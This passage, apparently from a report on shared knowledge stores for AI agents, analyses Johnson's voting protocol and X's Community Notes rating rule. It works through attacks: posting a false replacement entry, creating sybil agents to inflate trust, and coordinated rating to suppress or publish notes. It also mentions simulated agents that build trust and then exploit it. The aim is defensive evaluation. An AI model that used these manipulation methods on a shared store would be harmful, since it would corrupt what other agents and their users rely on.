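A store that replaces old entries also needs a way to restore them, because the new entry may be wrong. In an experiment in *MoM* (2026), the store received an object's location, then a mistaken report that it had moved, and finally a retraction of that report. Graphiti accepted the mistaken report in 135 of 140 cases. It kept the original location every time but marked it invalid, and the agent never recovered it after the retraction. A plain store that kept all three statements recovered it in more than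 90% of cases. If one new entry is enough to retire an old one in a shared store, an attacker could remove a well-confirmed entry by posting a single false replacement, and deleting the replacement would not necessarily restore the original.

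## Voting rules that protect independent judgement

If a single new entry can retire an old one, whoever posts last controls what other agents read. Johnson's Deliberative Curation, a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, has a panel of reviewers decide whether to retire an entry. A challenge only opens a review, whereas a flag in cq immediately lowers the entry's score.

### From proposal to retraction

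When an agent proposes an entry, software rejects badly formed text and near-duplicates, then notifies agents that follow the subject. If nobody objects within a few hours (Johnson suggests three for routine topics and six for sensitive ones), the entry becomes active. An objection must include a reason, and it triggers a formal vote on the entry.

Reviewers may first discuss the entry for a limited time. Each then votes for the entry, against it or neither, and adds a label such as "well-sourced" or "inaccurate". Software multiplies each vote by the reviewer's weight and adds up the results. If enough reviewers took part, a high total makes the entry active. A low total retracts it, and anything in between goes to an arbiter, who judges whether the process was fair, not whether the entry is true.

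A trusted agent can dispute an active entry. A new panel without the original reviewers then needs a larger quorum and a clearer majority to retract it. The disputing agent gains reputation if the dispute succeeds and loses some if the dispute is frivolous. The author of a retracted entry can resubmit it after a waiting period, with new evidence or a substantial revision.

The fast route looks like the weak point because it counts silence as approval. In Dellarocas and Wood's eBay data, silence often hid dissatisfaction. An entry about an obscure library may attract no reader in three hours and become active without any check. Johnson's reason for the rule is that some agents approve whatever they see. Asking for objections makes their approval irrelevant, but it doesn't ensure that anyone checks the entry.

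### Votes that nobody can copy

People who see earlier votes tend to follow them, as the experiment with one artificial upvote showed, so reviewers in Johnson's formal vote cannot see one another's votes until voting closes. Commit-reveal is one way to hide the votes. Each reviewer first combines the vote with a secret random number and publishes a hash of the two, a code that anyone can compute from them but nobody can turn back into them. After the deadline, reviewers publish their votes and random numbers, and anyone can recompute the hashes to check that nobody changed their vote. Without the random number, anyone could work out a vote by computing the hashes of all three possible votes and comparing them with the published one. If the reviewers trust the store's operator, the operator can instead hide the votes until the deadline.

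Confirmations that agents send after using an entry would be harder to seal, because agents want to see them before relying on the entry. Johnson's protocol avoids this problem by separating reviewers from readers.

However, discussion before the vote may undo some of the benefit, since a reviewer can follow a persuasive argument as easily as other reviewers' votes. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let agents read one another's answers, the answers converged but hardly became more accurate. Johnson's protocol also permits discussion in which reviewers make their own assessments before seeing anyone else's, which seems safer.

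### Weighing the voters

Johnson applies the Beta rule to agents instead of entries. An agent gains a positive point when reviewers accept its contribution or its vote matches the final decision, and a negative point when reviewers reject its contribution or its vote differs from the final decision. Both totals shrink while the agent is inactive, which leaves its score unchanged but makes each new point change it more. An agent with totals of 9 and 1, counting the rule's two starting points, scores 0.90, and one vote against the final decision lowers that to 0.82. After 100 idle rounds at the decay rate in Johnson's simulation, the same vote would lower it to 0.71.

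The other part of an agent's voting weight comes from EigenTrust. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina introduced it in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003) to reduce downloads of fake files in file-sharing networks. EigenTrust gives more weight to praise from trusted agents. Each agent's trust score therefore depends on everyone else's, so the software starts with a guess and recalculates the scores until they barely change.

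Take three agents that have reviewed entries together and scored one another on how well that went.

| Scores given by | to A | to B | to C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 8 | 2 |
| B | 3 | – | 1 |
| C | −2 | 10 | – |

The software first replaces negative scores with zero and divides each row by its total. A now gives 0.8 of its trust to B and 0.2 to C, while B gives 0.75 to A and 0.25 to C. C gives all of its trust to B, just as it would if it had given B one point instead of ten.

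Every agent then starts with a trust of one third. In each round the agents pass on 80% of their trust in these proportions, and the other 20% goes to agents that an administrator has endorsed, in this case only A. After one round,

A = 0.8 × 0.75 × ⅓ + 0.2 = 0.40,

B = 0.8 × (0.8 × ⅓ + 1 × ⅓) = 0.48,

C = 0.8 × (0.2 × ⅓ + 0.25 × ⅓) = 0.12.

The second round gives 0.49, 0.35 and 0.16, and the values settle at 0.44, 0.41 and 0.15.

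Finally, the software mixes trust with the Beta score:

weight = γ × Beta score + (1 − γ) × trust,

where γ sets the balance between them. If γ is 0.5 and the Beta scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the weights are about 0.67, 0.60 and 0.38. Johnson also sets a minimum and a maximum weight. One detail of the formula looks like an oversight. Trust values add up to 1 across the whole population, so among 100 agents the average is 0.01, and the Beta score would determine nearly all of the weight unless the store rescaled the trust values.

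In the example, C's owner can triple their trust by adding an agent D and having C and D praise only each other. This contradicts Johnson's argument that nobody can increase their trust by creating more identities when there are endorsed agents. C's trust settles at 0.26 and D's at 0.21, for a total of 0.47, up from C's original 0.15. The total rises because the trust that A and B give to C now circulates between C and D instead of returning to B. Adding more accounts would not raise it further.

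The protocol's limits on newcomers would slow this down. A new agent has the minimum voting weight, cannot review or dispute entries, and has its contributions examined more closely. D would have to build a record before its praise carried more weight. Johnson acknowledges that this is a weak barrier against a patient attacker, because starting another agent costs almost nothing and thousands of minimum weights can add up to more than the weight of the established agents.

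### What the simulation measured

Johnson tested the voting rules on 100 simulated agents of seven types.

| Type | Behaviour | Moderate adversity | Stress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | Votes by the entry's true quality | 40% | 25% |
| Lazy | Approves everything | 15% | 10% |
| Malicious | Manipulates votes | 10% | 20% |
| Broken | Fails now and then | 10% | 10% |
| Strategic | Games the rules selectively | 10% | 15% |
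| Sycophant | Agrees with the reviewer of highest reputation | 10% | 10% |
| Adaptive | Builds trust, then exploits it | 5% | 10% |

In each run, the agents judged 1,000 entries, half of them good, with five reviewers per entry. Johnson ran each setting 30 times and measured precision, the share of accepted entries that were good.

| Rule | Moderate adversity | Stress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full protocol | 0.826 | 0.807 |
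| Without reputation weights | 0.794 | 0.738 |
| Without sealed votes | 0.744 | 0.721 |
| Majority vote | 0.791 | 0.740 |
| One curator decides | 0.690 | 0.621 |
| Accept everything | 0.509 | 0.430 |

Sealed voting contributed more than any other component, 8.2 points under moderate adversity and 8.6 under stress. Reputation weights added 3.2 and 6.9 points. Without those weights, the protocol did almost exactly as well as majority vote, which suggests that the simulated majority vote was sealed too. If so, the protocol's lead over majority vote comes mainly from reputation. With open votes, the otherwise complete protocol did worse than majority vote. A store that can adopt only one of these mechanisms should therefore start with sealed voting, as Johnson also recommends.

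The size of that benefit depends on how the simulated sycophants behave. They made up a tenth of the agents, but Hashemi and colleagues found that visible counts influenced agents on many models, so sealed votes might help real agents more. However, the simulation makes honest reviewers look unusually reliable, because they vote by an entry's true quality. It also leaves out mistakes shared by every agent on one model, which sealed votes would not prevent.

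The simulation used no language models. Johnson represented discussion as a simple gain in accuracy, which made no measurable difference to precision. The simulation also left out arbitration and the fast route that most entries are supposed to take. It included penalties for repeated misconduct and limits on disputes, but no agent triggered them. Even at its best, the protocol accepted roughly one entry in six that fell below the standard for "good".

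### An argument that assumes its conclusion

Johnson argues that reputation will come to favour honest agents. If honest agents hold most of the voting weight, they usually decide the outcome. Their votes then match the outcome more often than other agents' votes do, so they gain reputation and hold even more of the weight. Johnson admits that this is circular, because it starts from the honest majority that the system is supposed to produce. The argument supports the narrower claim that an honest majority will tend to preserve itself.

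The stress test offers some further evidence, since the protocol still reached 0.807 when only 25% of the agents were honest. But the other 75% were not all working toward the same outcome. Lazy and broken agents don't coordinate, and even a malicious agent gains nothing from opposing every vote.

A shared misconception would be more dangerous. Suppose most reviewers run on a model that is wrong about Stripe's status codes, and one agent has tested the service. That agent votes against the false entry, loses, and receives a negative point for a correct vote. After five such votes, a new agent's Beta score would fall from 0.5 to 0.14. To counter this, agents that approved an entry lose reputation if a later dispute overturns it, and the agent that filed the dispute gains some. But filing a dispute requires a high reputation, which the dissenter may have lost by then.

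### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Johnson also replayed ratings from Community Notes, in which volunteers on the social network X write and rate corrections to misleading posts. On 1,670 notes, the protocol agreed with X's decision 98.9% of the time, and a plain majority vote agreed 99.1% of the time. This is weak evidence that a majority vote could replace X's special rule, because the sample contained only notes that X had classed as helpful or not helpful. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, report that 88.1% of all notes have neither status. Notes that appeal to only one side often fall in this group, so the replay left out most of the cases where the two rules would differ.

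X publishes a note when enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. An earlier version of the system, called Birdwatch, needed 84% of a note's ratings to be positive, which left it open to organised groups. In *Birdwatch* (2022), Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues describe the replacement, which predicts each rating as

overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

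A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The rater term is high for people who like most notes. The product is positive when a rater and a note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. The note term captures the remaining approval, and X normally publishes a note only if that term exceeds 0.40. The software estimates all the terms together, without being given anyone's viewpoint, by looking for values that bring its predictions close to the real ratings.

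In a small example, the overall mean is 0.17, as on X, and all raters are equally generous, each with a rater term of zero. One camp of raters has a viewpoint of −0.5 and the other has +0.5. Fitting a note then means drawing a straight line through its ratings, plotted against the raters' viewpoints. The line's slope is the note's viewpoint, and the note term is the line's height at viewpoint zero, minus 0.17.

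| Helpful ratings from the first camp | From the second camp | Share helpful | Note term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0.55 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 0.31 |
| 10 of 10 | No ratings | 100% | 0.35 |

Only the first note passes. The second has the same share of helpful ratings, but its line slopes steeply from one camp to the other and is lower in the middle. The third fails despite unanimous support because all its ratings come from one camp. A steep line fits such ratings as well as a high flat one, so the result depends on a penalty that the software applies to large terms. The table uses the penalty weights that Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) list in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, applied once per rating. The weight is 0.15 for the note term and only 0.03 for viewpoints, so explaining the approval by viewpoint incurs a smaller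 penalty. In this simplified version, a thousand more helpful ratings from the same camp would leave the score at 0.35.

### How people could manipulate the rule

Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings. Even when all raters were honest, more than 40% of the helpful notes usually went unpublished. They then added raters who marked down notes that deserved publication. X's software discards raters whose ratings match the final outcomes less than two thirds of the time, and this filter worked until about 12% of raters were consistently bad. At that point the bad raters influenced the outcomes so much that their ratings looked accurate. Johnson's reputation system could fail in the same way. In Truong's simulations, bad raters who targeted only one side's notes could suppress nearly all of them when they made up between 5% and 20% of raters, without affecting the other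 side's notes.

Selvam and colleagues studied the opposite attack, in which someone gets a note published that should fail. The software infers viewpoints from past ratings, so one party can give its accounts rating histories that make them look like opponents, then have them agree on the note. In tests on historical data, fewer than ten such ratings would have lifted up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores over the threshold. The estimated cost was about $30 per note, nearly all of it for phone numbers to verify the accounts. The tests covered only the rating model, and X has other safeguards, such as a search for accounts that often rate the same notes.

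X has since added a defence that came out of this work. It recalculates a note's score using only ratings X requested from contributors, and withholds the note if the new score differs too much from the original. Attackers can't choose which notes X asks them to rate, so if X asked 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts.

New raters are another weak point. The software assumes they are neutral, and neutral raters affect the note term most, according to Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*. Johnson's protocol instead gives newcomers the least weight. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026) reports that X limits the risk by admitting only people who have been active for at least six months and have a verified phone number and a clean record. Goyal and colleagues would give more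 weight to raters whose ratings track the estimated quality of notes after the software removes the effect of viewpoint. On real ratings, this method reached the same accuracy with 26% to 40% fewer ratings. But the quality estimates come from the same raters, so the method has some of the same circularity as Johnson's argument.

### AI writers and human raters

X has let AI systems propose notes since September 2025, but only people rate them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, a 2025 proposal, recommended this division of work.

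Li and Bakker's AI writer posted 1,614 notes on X over three months, and *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compares them with human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, right and centre all rated the AI notes higher on average. But X published only 13% of them, compared with 18% of the human notes. The AI writer usually had to wait for users to report a post, so its notes arrived later and received fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. Among raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, 0.21 against 0.18.

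*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones. Its notes received only 22% of all ratings, partly because the software deletes a note when early ratings suggest it will fail.

Both studies measured whether raters found notes helpful, not whether the notes were true. Miller and colleagues cite earlier research that found 97% of a sample of notes about Covid-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. But X trains its note writer on what raters have liked, and as it gets better at pleasing both camps, it could also get better at writing errors that neither camp notices.

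### Would the rule work among agents?

The rule is attractive for a shared store because it can discount repetition without a record of which agents share a model. In the earlier example, cq gave the maximum score to an entry with 300 confirmations from one model. X's rule could treat those confirmations like the third note in the table and give the entry only 0.35. However, the software would first have to identify these agents as a camp from their past disagreements with others. If they had rarely disagreed with other agents, it would place everyone near zero, and the same unanimous support would score 0.72.

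Agents may not disagree enough. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents know when not to act, models from two other companies judged the same cases as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and reached the same verdict 92% to 97% of the time. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compared nine models with human raters on ten questions about online comments. On nine of the questions, the models agreed with one another more than the human raters did.

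Any remaining disagreement may depend on which company made the model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation* (2025), 13 models rated how private various texts were, and models from one company tended to agree more with each other than with other companies' models. If company were the main dividing line, X's rule would require support from several companies' models. But when models from different companies share an error, they don't disagree, so the software would rate the false entry as high quality.

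Raters could also be divided by ability. *Rating the Raters* found that more capable models tended to judge comments more severely. X's rater term can adjust for general strictness, but not for a skill that shows only on certain entries. If strong models repeatedly caught subtle security holes that weak ones missed, the software could treat the difference as one of viewpoint. It would then hold back a sound warning until the weak models agreed with it.

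Other disagreements arise because agents work in different environments. Wilson's advice about a 30-second database timeout is right for one company and wrong for another. X's rule would probably leave such an entry unpublished, although agents at the first company need it. It would be better to find out how the two groups differ and add that condition to the entry. A single viewpoint scale could hardly represent every combination of software version, operating system and company policy. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X uses only one scale to avoid finding false patterns in sparse data.

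Creating fake opponents would also be cheaper. An operator could run agents on several models, give them different instructions and have them rate thousands of entries automatically. On X, an attacker's main expense is a phone number for each account. An agent would need one only if the store required it.

X's practice of choosing whom to ask should transfer better than its rating formula. A store could pick reviewers at random from different owners, have them test an entry and keep their votes sealed. Picking by owner instead of by agent would stop an operator from improving its odds of being picked by starting a thousand more agents. Johnson's simulation assigned reviewers at random, with some weighting, but the protocol lets any established agent join any review, so the published results don't show how well it would work if a group of agents all chose to review the same entry.
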